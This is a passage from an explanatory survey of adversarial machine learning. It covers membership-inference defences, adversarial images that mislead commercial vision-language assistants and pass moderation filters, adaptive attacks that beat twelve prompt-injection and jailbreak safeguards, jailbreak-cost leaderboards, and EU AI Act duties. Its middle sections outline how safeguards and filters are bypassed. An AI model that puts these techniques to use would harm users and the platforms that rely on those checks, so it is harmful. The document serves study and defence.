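3. MemGuard applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a set limit.
4. If someone repeats a query, MemGuard returns the same scores, so the attacker cannot compare altered and unaltered versions.

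MemGuard's noise also fooled the attackers' classifiers, because adversarial examples transfer between models. Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on Texas hospital records, lists of places people had visited, and tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer. With enough noise, it made every attack they tried on the location data and the cancer images no better than random guessing. These attacks included two adaptive ones, one that adversarially trained the membership classifier and one that rounded the scores to one decimal place.

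The original evaluation of MemGuard did not try the simplest test, which guesses that an example was in the training data if the model labels it correctly. MemGuard never changes the predicted label, so this test works exactly as well with the defence as without it. The Texas model had 99.98% training accuracy and 51.59% test accuracy, so the test is 74.2% accurate on it. The best attack in the original evaluation reached 74.0% with no defence in place.

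### Attacks that see only the label

Choquette-Choo and colleagues improved on the simplest test by measuring how robust the model's label is to changes in the input. The attacker makes many randomly altered copies of a record and counts how often the label stays the same. Training records tend to lie further from the decision boundary, so their labels change less often. For images, the attacker can instead search for the smallest change that alters the label, using only the labels the model returns.

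Their results for the Texas hospital records were:

| Attack | Accuracy without a defence | Accuracy with MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Simplest test | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| Labels of randomly altered copies | 80.3% | 80.3% |

MemGuard had masked the information in the scores but left it in the model, much as obfuscated gradients hide a weakness. The table also contains a warning sign for designers. If an attack with access to all the scores does worse than one with access to only the label, the defence is probably just masking the scores.

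The attack on hospital records took 10,000 queries per record. On CIFAR-10, about 2,500 queries per image, costing roughly $0.25, were enough to match the best attack that used confidence scores. These models had small training sets and were badly overfitted, which helps an attacker. *OSLO* (2024) reports that label-only attacks of this kind struggle to identify many members without also misidentifying many non-members as members.

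An experiment by Choquette-Choo and colleagues also shows that a smaller gap between training and test accuracy does not guarantee privacy. They trained networks on slightly shifted copies of each image, a common way to improve accuracy. Test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and the gap narrowed, but an attack that queried the model with shifted copies became more successful. As with adversarial training, the network's predictions had become more stable around its training images than around new ones.

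*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) describes imperceptible changes to an image that cause a membership test to wrongly classify it as training data. A positive result is therefore weak evidence that a company trained on someone's photograph if that person could have altered the file before the test.

### Training for privacy and robustness together

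Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one training record will hardly change the probability of any training result. The usual method limits how much each record can affect each weight update, then adds random noise to the update.

In symbols, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

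Here M is the training method, δ is a small allowance for failure, and ε is the privacy loss, not the perturbation budget. If δ is zero and half of the candidates are members, a membership attack can be right at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. This limit is 73% when ε is 1 and practically 100% when ε is 100.

Strong privacy guarantees are hard to combine with high accuracy. Choquette-Choo and colleagues matched the accuracy of undefended networks only with an ε above 100, which makes the guarantee almost meaningless. They got the best balance by first training a network on non-private data, then using differential privacy to adapt it to the private records.

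Private training also tends to make models less robust. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) attributes this to the limits on updates and the added noise, which slow learning and leave a less smooth decision boundary. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives a bound for small networks, suggesting that privacy noise can make them more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

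Combining adversarial training with differentially private training can greatly reduce accuracy. When Luo and Li did this on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 81.34% to 38.64% and robust accuracy from 35.96% to 23.94%, even though they added so little noise that the formal privacy guarantee would have been very weak. On CIFAR-100, they found that private training disproportionately reduced accuracy on typical images, which had been at little risk of exposure. Adversarial training also uses altered copies of each record, so the designer has to account for their effect on the privacy guarantee.

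Certified defences may be easier to combine with differential privacy, because both can rely on random noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) adds noise during training and again when the model classifies an input, much like randomized smoothing. The resulting certificate holds against an attacker who adds or removes a limited number of training records and makes a small change to the input. Private training can therefore contribute to a proof of robustness, although noise at either stage usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

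## Altered images and AI assistants, 2023–2026

A face recogniser returns a name, which a person can often check at a glance. But a vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so when an altered image misleads it, the mistake comes with a confident explanation. People now use these models to check news photographs, compare products and ask whether a medicine is safe, and they usually assume that the model receives the same picture they see. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this assumption by using techniques about ten years old to mislead leading commercial assistants.

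### How a picture becomes features

A vision-language model usually combines an image encoder with a language model. The encoder turns a picture into features, which are lists of numbers that describe its content. With a common version of OpenAI's CLIP encoder, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The encoder cuts a picture 224 pixels wide and high into 256 squares.
2. It turns each square into a list of numbers, then combines the lists through many layers until they describe objects and scenes instead of colours.
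3. A small extra network converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words.
4. The language model processes them together with the user's question and writes an answer.

The language model never receives the pixels. If the features describe a dog, it will write about a dog.

OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures with captions, so that a picture and its caption would have similar features. An attacker can therefore aim for the features of another picture or of a phrase. Zhang and colleagues looked for the altered image x that maximises

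sum over f of cos( f(x), f(target) ), with no colour value more than ε from the original

Each f is a public encoder. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a cheap watch has features (4, −3) and a luxury watch has (3, 4). Their similarity is (4 × 3 − 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0. If small changes to the pixels move the cheap watch's features to (4, 3), the similarity rises to 24/25, or 0.96. Zhang and colleagues made such changes with 15,000 steps of projected gradient descent, usually with a budget of 8/255.

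### Why the changes work on closed products

The attacker can't inspect the encoder inside a commercial assistant, so an image altered using another encoder has to work on that one too. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use CLIP, BLIP-2 uses the related EVA-CLIP, and InternVL3 and Kimi-VL use different encoders. In a preliminary test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies attacks on shopping agents, altered images succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP, 52% on EVA-CLIP, and 45% and 39% on two less closely related encoders. The attack evidently relied partly on details peculiar to CLIP, but it still often worked on the other encoders.

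An altered image is more likely to fool other models if it is computed on several open models at once, because a change that misleads all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. In the same work, images computed on one of two open models fooled GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 13% or 16% of the time, depending on which was used. Images computed on both fooled it 41% of the time, and adding more models raised this only to 45%.

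Zhang and colleagues think their changes transfer because they contain recognisable content. When they started from a random image and aimed for the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", the result showed a figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words. Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, then used it to produce a realistic picture of Musk smoking. If this explanation is right, the attack should work on any encoder that organises pictures in roughly the way CLIP does.

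### An honest answer about a different picture

Zhang and colleagues call their attack "AI authority laundering". The user sees one picture, but the model processes features that resemble another and answers according to those features. The user takes the answer as a judgement on the picture they see.

To plan an attack, they imagine someone who can secretly swap the picture that the model receives. Anything this person couldn't achieve is also beyond an attacker who can only alter pixels. For example, no picture would make an honest model with access to the news say that Elon Musk died today. But an attacker could post an image of a headline saying that a famous billionaire had died, alter it so that the model perceives a photograph of Musk, and ask "who is it?" The model would answer "Elon Musk", which is correct for the photograph it perceives but false as an answer about the headline.

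Training a model to be honest does not help against these attacks, because an honest model still bases its answers on its features, and the altered image has made those features wrong. Training it to refuse harmful requests does not help much either, because "Is this safe to take during pregnancy?" is a reasonable question. A reputation for honesty makes the attack more useful, since people are more likely to believe the answer.

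GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were partly protected in one case because they refused to identify people in photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore left both models out of their main identity test. But when the researchers altered a screenshot of an article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, both models named Musk every time, even though Ahn's name appeared in the article.

### News photographs, faces and medicines

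The first large test used eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Zhang and colleagues altered each photograph to match the phrase "fake news", then asked each of six models five times whether the photograph was genuine. In the second test, they altered photographs of ten public figures to make each resemble each of the other nine, giving 90 pairs.

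| Model | Historical photographs called fake | True person missed | Attacker's choice named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (a different version in each test) | 100% | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | Declined to identify people | Declined to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Declined to identify people | Declined to identify people |

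The first column is the hardest to interpret. The photographs showed real events, but they had been altered in a way that left visible noise. In a separate experiment, several of the models correctly identified the altered version of a picture when asked which one was manipulated. Some of the "fake" verdicts may therefore reflect the noise rather than the features of "fake news". Testing photographs with equally strong noise aimed at an unrelated phrase would separate the two explanations.

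The identity results don't have this problem, because noise alone would not make a model identify someone as the person the attacker chose. They also show that hiding someone's identity is much easier than replacing it with a chosen one, as Sharif and colleagues found with printed glasses in 2016.

In the most worrying example, Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, so that models would identify it as a prenatal supplement. In every trial, five of the six models described it as safe to take during pregnancy. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the drug and gave a warning. The result comes from a single picture, and the attack needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one.

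Sellers could use the same method. Every model initially recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one. After the researchers altered the picture of the $50 watch to resemble a $10,000 Rolex, every model recommended the $50 watch instead.

### Getting past moderation

Online services also use vision-language models to decide which pictures to accept. Zhang and colleagues made 100 versions of ten explicit images, altered to resemble dolls or teddy bears. Two commercial detectors flagged the originals with average confidence above 98% but rated the altered versions harmless. Three image generators refused to turn the originals into cartoons but accepted 70% to 100% of the altered versions, depending on the generator and the toy. The cartoons kept the explicit content.

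Two other tests exploited rules that depend on who is in the picture. Grok's image generator refused every request for a certain sexualised edit to pictures of women, but accepted the same request for pictures of men. When the researchers altered AI-generated pictures of women to resemble men, the generator accepted 81% of the requests. A Google image generator refused all requests to edit photographs of public figures, but accepted 86% after the researchers altered the photographs to resemble invented people.

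The generator then drew the original person, although some of the results only resembled the public figure. The researchers suggest that the check depends on the features, which the attack has changed, while the generator reproduces the visible content, which has hardly changed.

### Where the image attack fails

The attack works less well on pictures with prominent text, probably because these models are good at reading. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a news article, every model relied on the text instead. The attack worked when they altered the whole screenshot, but not if the user asked what the article said about the person. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also states that its attack is not designed for text-rich screenshots.

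Long answers can also expose the attack. The researchers altered a picture of Tylenol, a common painkiller, to resemble Roaccutane, and Grok warned that the drug could severely harm a baby. Its explanation mentioned Roaccutane, which an attentive user might notice. When asked for a single sentence, Grok left out the name.

The changes are sometimes visible, especially in high-resolution pictures. At a budget of 4/255, the identity attack almost never produced the chosen name. The researchers also selected the original and target pictures by hand, and some combinations worked much better than others. But an attacker can also choose pictures by hand and test the results on a private account before posting one. Even a defence that stopped 95% of altered images would only make the attacker try more versions.

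Later models remain vulnerable. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), from October, tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on each of five models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6. Its attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier method. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), from the same month, includes examples in which commercial assistants described an altered picture of a panda as a dog and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants.

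Zhang and colleagues don't expect a robust encoder soon, so they suggest changing the systems around the encoder. An assistant could describe what it sees before giving a verdict, so users could spot a mismatch. Cameras could sign photographs cryptographically to help prove where a picture came from. Platforms could also limit how widely an assistant's verdicts spread, or label them as possibly manipulated.

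### Images that target the model's behaviour

Other attacks try to change what the model does with a picture it has perceived correctly. Since 2023, researchers have altered images to make models break their rules or follow hidden instructions. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) describes pictures that steer how a model interprets them, for example to add spin or misinformation. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, reports that images altered at Florida International University nearly doubled the number of harmful replies from BLIP-2, an open model.

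Zhang and colleagues note that this kind of image transfers unreliably between models, while images that change what a model perceives transfer consistently. Text therefore poses the larger risk to a closed assistant's behaviour.

### Twelve safeguards re-tested

Attacks on a language model's behaviour fall into two main groups. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the user. Safeguards against both had seemed to work well. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve of them, most of which had attack success rates near zero when first reported.

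The research team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They found that designers had usually tested their safeguards on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the safeguard. They considered this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. Their own tests adapted to each safeguard:

| Kind of safeguard | Safeguards tested | Success rate of the new attacks |
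|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The researchers mostly reused each safeguard's original test, so the attack success rates cannot be used to rank the safeguards. The change within a single test is more informative. Against MetaSecAlign, for example, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

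These failures resemble earlier ones in image recognition. A filter is a classifier, so an attacker can fool it and the main model together, as Carlini and Wagner did with ten detectors of altered images in 2017. Training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones, unlike the adversarial training that has held up for images. Keeping a safeguard's workings secret helped only a little, as the attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how the safeguard worked and 95% when the attacker did.

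With images, a program that follows gradients easily beats a person. Gradient attacks on text are still unreliable, because text consists of separate words that an attacker cannot adjust by tiny amounts. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the team's automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants between them succeeded on every task. This compares one program with hundreds of people, but it shows that a safeguard that survives automated attacks may still fail against people.

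### What counts as a successful attack?

Rando and colleagues, including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, argued in 2025 that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure for language models than for images. They later retitled the paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

A jailbreak has no perturbation budget, because a model should never produce certain content, whatever the user writes. It is also not always clear what should count as a successful jailbreak, whereas an attack on an image classifier succeeds when the classifier gives the wrong label. For example, if a user types out a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the model produces forbidden content but the user learns nothing new.

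Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Suppose that 60 of 100 attacks get an answer instead of a refusal, but only 20 of the answers contain anything dangerous. The attack success rate is 60% or 20%, depending on which the judge counts. A safeguard can also get an excellent score only because its filter works much like the judge and misses the same harmful replies. Companies also update their models without notice, so nobody can repeat an earlier test on the same system.

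Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on the one used for software vulnerabilities. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The scale would help to separate serious jailbreaks from trivial ones, but it rates known attacks and cannot show that a model will resist new ones.

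Rando and colleagues also consider the objection that slower progress is to be expected now that researchers are tackling real security problems instead of artificial ones. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but think the worst case has barely improved.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each safeguard could be broken at all, not how much work it took. The amount of work may matter more to a company, because many would-be attackers have little money or skill, and repeated attempts give the company a chance to notice them.

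Layered safeguards are meant to increase that work. A company can filter requests, monitor the model's reasoning and internal signals, and filter its replies. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, 0.1% get through when their mistakes are independent, but 10% get through when all three miss the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks could still get past several filters combined, so assuming independence is optimistic.

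In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, estimated the cost of bypassing the safeguards of four leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined publicly known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and another 500 chosen with expert guidance. They counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

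| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower limits because the researchers found nothing. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, and argues that other companies could copy them. The results also helped to change the mind of FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, who had been pessimistic about such defences until recently but is now relatively optimistic, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

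The comparison is good evidence that some models are much harder to break than others, but weaker evidence that the best ones are secure. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, the kind Nasr and colleagues used. The dollar figures also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. And Claude Fable 5 had been jailbroken before FAR.AI tested it. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounts that the US government restricted access to the model in June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions at the end of that month after Anthropic had dealt with the problem. FAR.AI's test took place about two weeks later.

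In a public competition in November 2026, participants could learn from each reply as they attacked AI models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model, to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 231 tries for an even chance against the first and 6 against the second. This supports the argument that defences help by making attacks take more effort, since 231 suspicious requests from one account are much easier to notice than 6. But a determined attacker can still expect to succeed eventually unless someone intervenes. Attackers can also switch to a less protected model, so strong defences on one model help less when another can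 do the same harm.

Layered defences probably hinder attacks with altered images less than they hinder other attacks. The conversation about Roaccutane contains an ordinary question and a polite, plausible answer, so a filter that checks it would be unlikely to flag it. The attacker does most of the work on public encoders, where the company cannot observe it. A user who has never seen the original picture may also upload the altered one in good faith.

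## Ethical disputes and legal duties, 2018–2026

Altering a picture of a medicine to mislead pregnant women is plainly wrong, though someone who unknowingly uploads the altered picture has done nothing wrong. Other attacks are harder to judge, because the system under attack may itself do harm, or the attacker may be a researcher who wants it fixed. The law has only begun to deal with adversarial examples, and the main European duty to guard against them does not apply until December 2027.

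### Can an attack be justified?

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argued that attacks can protect people from the systems that watch them, so stronger defences can do harm. Employers, landlords and the police mostly use face recognition on people who have little say in whether it is used. In 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, called for machine learning "incapable of being deceived" without specifying who might try to deceive it.

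Photographers could alter pictures of a protest so that software cannot identify the protesters. Someone could use membership inference to find out whether a company had trained a face recogniser on their photograph, which might support a court case. An attack that recovers a lender's secret model may be one of the few ways to check whether the model relies on race or gender. When a company blocks such attacks to protect its customers, it also stops people from using them to investigate the company.

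Albert and colleagues also described how an arms race might make surveillance more intrusive. In their example, protesters wear masks, and the state buys software that can recognise partly covered faces. The protesters switch to adversarial clothing and then to printed glasses, while the state strengthens its models and finally turns to iris scans or recognising people by their walk. But the protesters' attacks drive this escalation as much as the state's defences do, so the example is also a reason not to rely on attacks.

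The main reply is that criminals can use the same tools. Albert and colleagues conceded that a face recogniser cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes frauds against ID.me, which checked the identities of people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. According to prosecutors, one man later used wigs in a $2.5 million fraud. Making ID.me's face recogniser harder to fool protects public money and the people whose identities fraudsters steal.

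*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) distinguishes good uses by requiring that they introduce no new kinds of harm to society. This is hard to guarantee for a published pattern, because anyone can print it. But suppressing research on patterns would have done little to stop the ID.me fraudsters, who apparently needed nothing so advanced.

A particular defence is easier to judge when we ask who will use the system and on whom. Albert and colleagues recommended that sellers refuse to help clients harden systems against protesters, and that they turn away governments with poor human-rights records. They admitted that similar voluntary rules had not solved the related problem of commercial spyware. Schneier, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, distrusts adversarial clothing but quotes a more favourable view, that the clothing is a visible sign of resistance even when it fails.

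In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) examined whether researchers had considered these questions by reading 88 social impact statements from papers on attacks and defences at the 2020 NeurIPS conference. They judged that 62 treated robustness as good in itself, whatever the system was for. Thirty-eight portrayed attackers as bad and defenders as good, 8 rejected that view, and 42 took no clear position. The statements are weak evidence of what the researchers believed, because the conference required them and 58 mainly restated their papers' conclusions.

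### Who answers for a known weakness?

Suppose someone plants a false stop sign that reliably fools one model of car. One of these cars brakes sharply, and the vehicle behind hits it. The attacker is the obvious person to blame, but the police may never find them, and the manufacturer may have known about the weakness for years.

The manufacturer, unlike a driver, can test for the weakness and correct it in every car, but no known method removes it completely. Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so a manufacturer that adopts one to prevent attacks may cause other accidents. A rule requiring the most robust model available could therefore make the roads more dangerous.

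Courts often judge liability by asking whether a company took reasonable care. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) urged researchers to rank attacks and defences by importance, so that lawyers could work out what reasonable care requires. It also asked designers to build in logs and alarms. Without a record of the system's inputs, such as camera images, it may be impossible to prove that an attack took place.

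The organisation that operates a system shares responsibility if it ignores the system's stated limits. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, calls this organisation the deployer and calls the company that puts the system on the market the provider. According to *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024), most of the Act's duties fall on providers, who must report serious incidents to the authorities. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists a duty to describe a high-risk system's robustness, and the limits of that robustness, in its instructions.

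Responsibility can also pass from one company to another. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes, unless it clearly specified that nobody should change the system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the product's terms may therefore leave the new provider answerable for weaknesses it was never told about.

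The AI Act does not itself compensate the injured driver. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a weakness makes a product defective, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by arguing that a third party exploited it. A manufacturer may have a defence if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, but that would be hard to argue about adversarial examples. The driver could still lose if the court decided that the public was not entitled to expect a car to recognise a forged sign.

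### Unequal protection

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021), Han Xu and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. On cars, it had 93% clean accuracy and 67% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. On cats, the figures were only 65% and 17%. Each class had the same number of training images, and ordinary training did not produce such a large disparity.

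Xu and colleagues traced the problem partly to classes that vary more than others and are therefore harder to learn. An invented example shows how this works. A classifier separates two equally common classes by a single score. One class is uniform, with an average of −3 and a standard deviation of 1. The other is varied, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. With no attack, the boundary that gives the fewest mistakes is at −0.78. If an attacker can move any score by 1, the best boundary is at −0.34, closer to the varied class. The error rates, assuming bell-shaped distributions, are:

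| Boundary | Attack? | Varied class | Uniform class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 8.3% | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| Robust | No | 4.7% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Robust | Yes | 12.1% | 4.8% | 8.5% |

The robust boundary lowers the average error under attack, but the varied class does worse with and without an attack. A company that reported only the average would describe this as an improvement.

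Vedant Nanda and colleagues looked for similar differences between groups of people in *Fairness Through Robustness* (2021). They estimated how far each input lay from the network's decision boundary, since an attacker needs a smaller change when the boundary is close. The study covered several networks, tested on general photographs and two collections of faces. In almost every case, some groups were easier to attack than others, and sometimes the groups differed by race or gender. A face recogniser could therefore be equally accurate for two groups when no one is attacking it, but much more vulnerable to impersonation attacks for one of them.

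Later work suggests that stronger protection can worsen the inequality. Ma, Wang and Liu reported in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (2022) that larger budgets in adversarial training widened the gap in robust accuracy between classes. Vassilev and colleagues also list a trade-off between robustness and fairness guarantees.

Defenders of robust training can argue that some classes are harder to classify than others, and that a difference in accuracy between cats and cars wrongs nobody. Xu and colleagues also showed that designers could reduce the disparity by giving more weight to the classes with low accuracy. These arguments are weaker when the classes correspond to groups of people and the designer has not measured the disparity. Reporting the worst group's accuracy alongside the average, with and without an attack, would at least reveal the designer's choice.

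### Publishing an attack

Researchers who break a deployed system have to decide whether to publish the method. If they do, users learn that the system is unsafe, other researchers can check the attack, and the company comes under pressure to respond. The flawed 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning showed why such checks matter. But a published program also lets people use an attack they could not have devised themselves. Albert and colleagues read 88 statements, of which 23 raised security concerns, and this was the most common one. Only five of the 88 discussed the ethics of carrying out the research itself.

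For ordinary software, the usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a flaw to the maker privately, allows time for a repair (often 90 days), then publishes. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) notes that machine-learning engineers rarely describe their problems in the terms used for managing software vulnerabilities. Coordinated disclosure also fits adversarial examples less well, because there may be no complete repair to wait for.

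Researchers who attacked live products have made different choices:

- Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reveal training data. They told OpenAI and published about 90 days later.
- Skylight's attack on Cylance's antivirus software became public three days before there was a fix.
- The researchers who copied Proofpoint's scoring model obtained an entry in the public record of software vulnerabilities.
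- The team that tested commercial cars published its results but did not reveal exactly which models had failed.

The car team's compromise gives the public a reason to demand better testing without telling an attacker which cars to target. It also leaves the owners of those cars unaware of the risk.

Delaying disclosure of an attack is most useful when the system's maker can act before the deadline, such as by adding a filter or removing a feature that attackers can easily manipulate. Delay can do harm when the target is a tool that people use to protect themselves. If a researcher finds a way to defeat a photo cloak like Fawkes and stays silent for three months, more people will post pictures that the tool cannot protect.

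### NIST on the limits of defences

NIST's taxonomy gives companies and regulators a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. In it, Vassilev and colleagues write that the field has a history of testing defences against weak attackers, only for stronger attacks to break them.

NIST's guidelines on adversarial machine learning list three kinds of defence that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which checks a model's outputs mathematically but takes a great deal of computation. The guidelines call the trade-off between robustness and accuracy "inherent", but other researchers dispute this. Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) reports Vassilev's view that there are theoretical limits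 to how strong current defences can be.

The document is voluntary and sets no legal standard. It does not recommend how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the use. A lawyer could still cite it as evidence that a developer should have known about the problem by March 2025, but it gives no figure for how robust the developer's system should have been.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

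The AI Act makes some of this advice a legal duty for high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses of AI affecting safety or fundamental rights. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must also withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses.

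Paragraph 5 defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model produce a mistake. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent and detect such attacks, respond to them and limit their effects. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. This wording does not require the model itself to be robust, so a provider might meet the duty partly with a second sensor, a limit on repeated queries or a human check.

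The EU AI Act specifies no perturbation budget, standard attack or minimum robust accuracy. Under the Act, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the Act does not define robustness precisely enough, and that it is unclear how much detail the technical standards will add. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in the provisions and a mismatch between their terms and those used in machine-learning research. For example, researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, while Article 15 covers faults and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs.

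A vague rule has an advantage here, because providers soon start optimising for a fixed test. If the law required a certain score on AutoAttack, providers could tune their models to its four attacks. But a vague rule also lets a provider claim that a weak test was appropriate, and an inspector will have little basis for disputing that claim until there are detailed standards.

Article 15 also affects the argument about protesters. The Act's high-risk uses include systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. The Act bans most live use of these systems by police in public places, but where it permits them, the provider must guard against adversarial examples. The Act makes no exception for people who wear adversarial patterns to protect their privacy. The duty may therefore require the hardening that Albert and colleagues feared, although the words "where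 appropriate" leave its scope open to dispute.

### When the duty applies, and to what

Most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending regulation postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, no provider is yet under the duty in Article 15. How it will affect some of the systems in this subject depends on which of the Act's lists they fall under:

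| System | Position under the amended Act |
|---|---|
| Face recognition that searches for people at a distance | Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component of a medical device that needs outside approval | Article 15 applies from 2 August 2028 |
| Sign recognition in a car | Article 15 does not apply directly; EU vehicle law is to adopt corresponding requirements |
| Face check that only confirms a user's claimed identity | Normally outside the high-risk category for biometric systems |
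| Ordinary spam filter | Normally not high-risk |

The duty therefore leaves out several of the systems that attackers have most reason to fool. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have separate duties, already in force, which include documented adversarial testing. These duties do not make every assistant built on such a model a high-risk system.

Existing products get a further exemption. A company that lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A face-recognition product launched in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years with no duty under Article 15 to resist adversarial examples. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

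This exemption could discourage providers from improving old models. Redesigning a model to resist a new attack may count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the Act, while a provider that leaves the weakness alone keeps the exemption.

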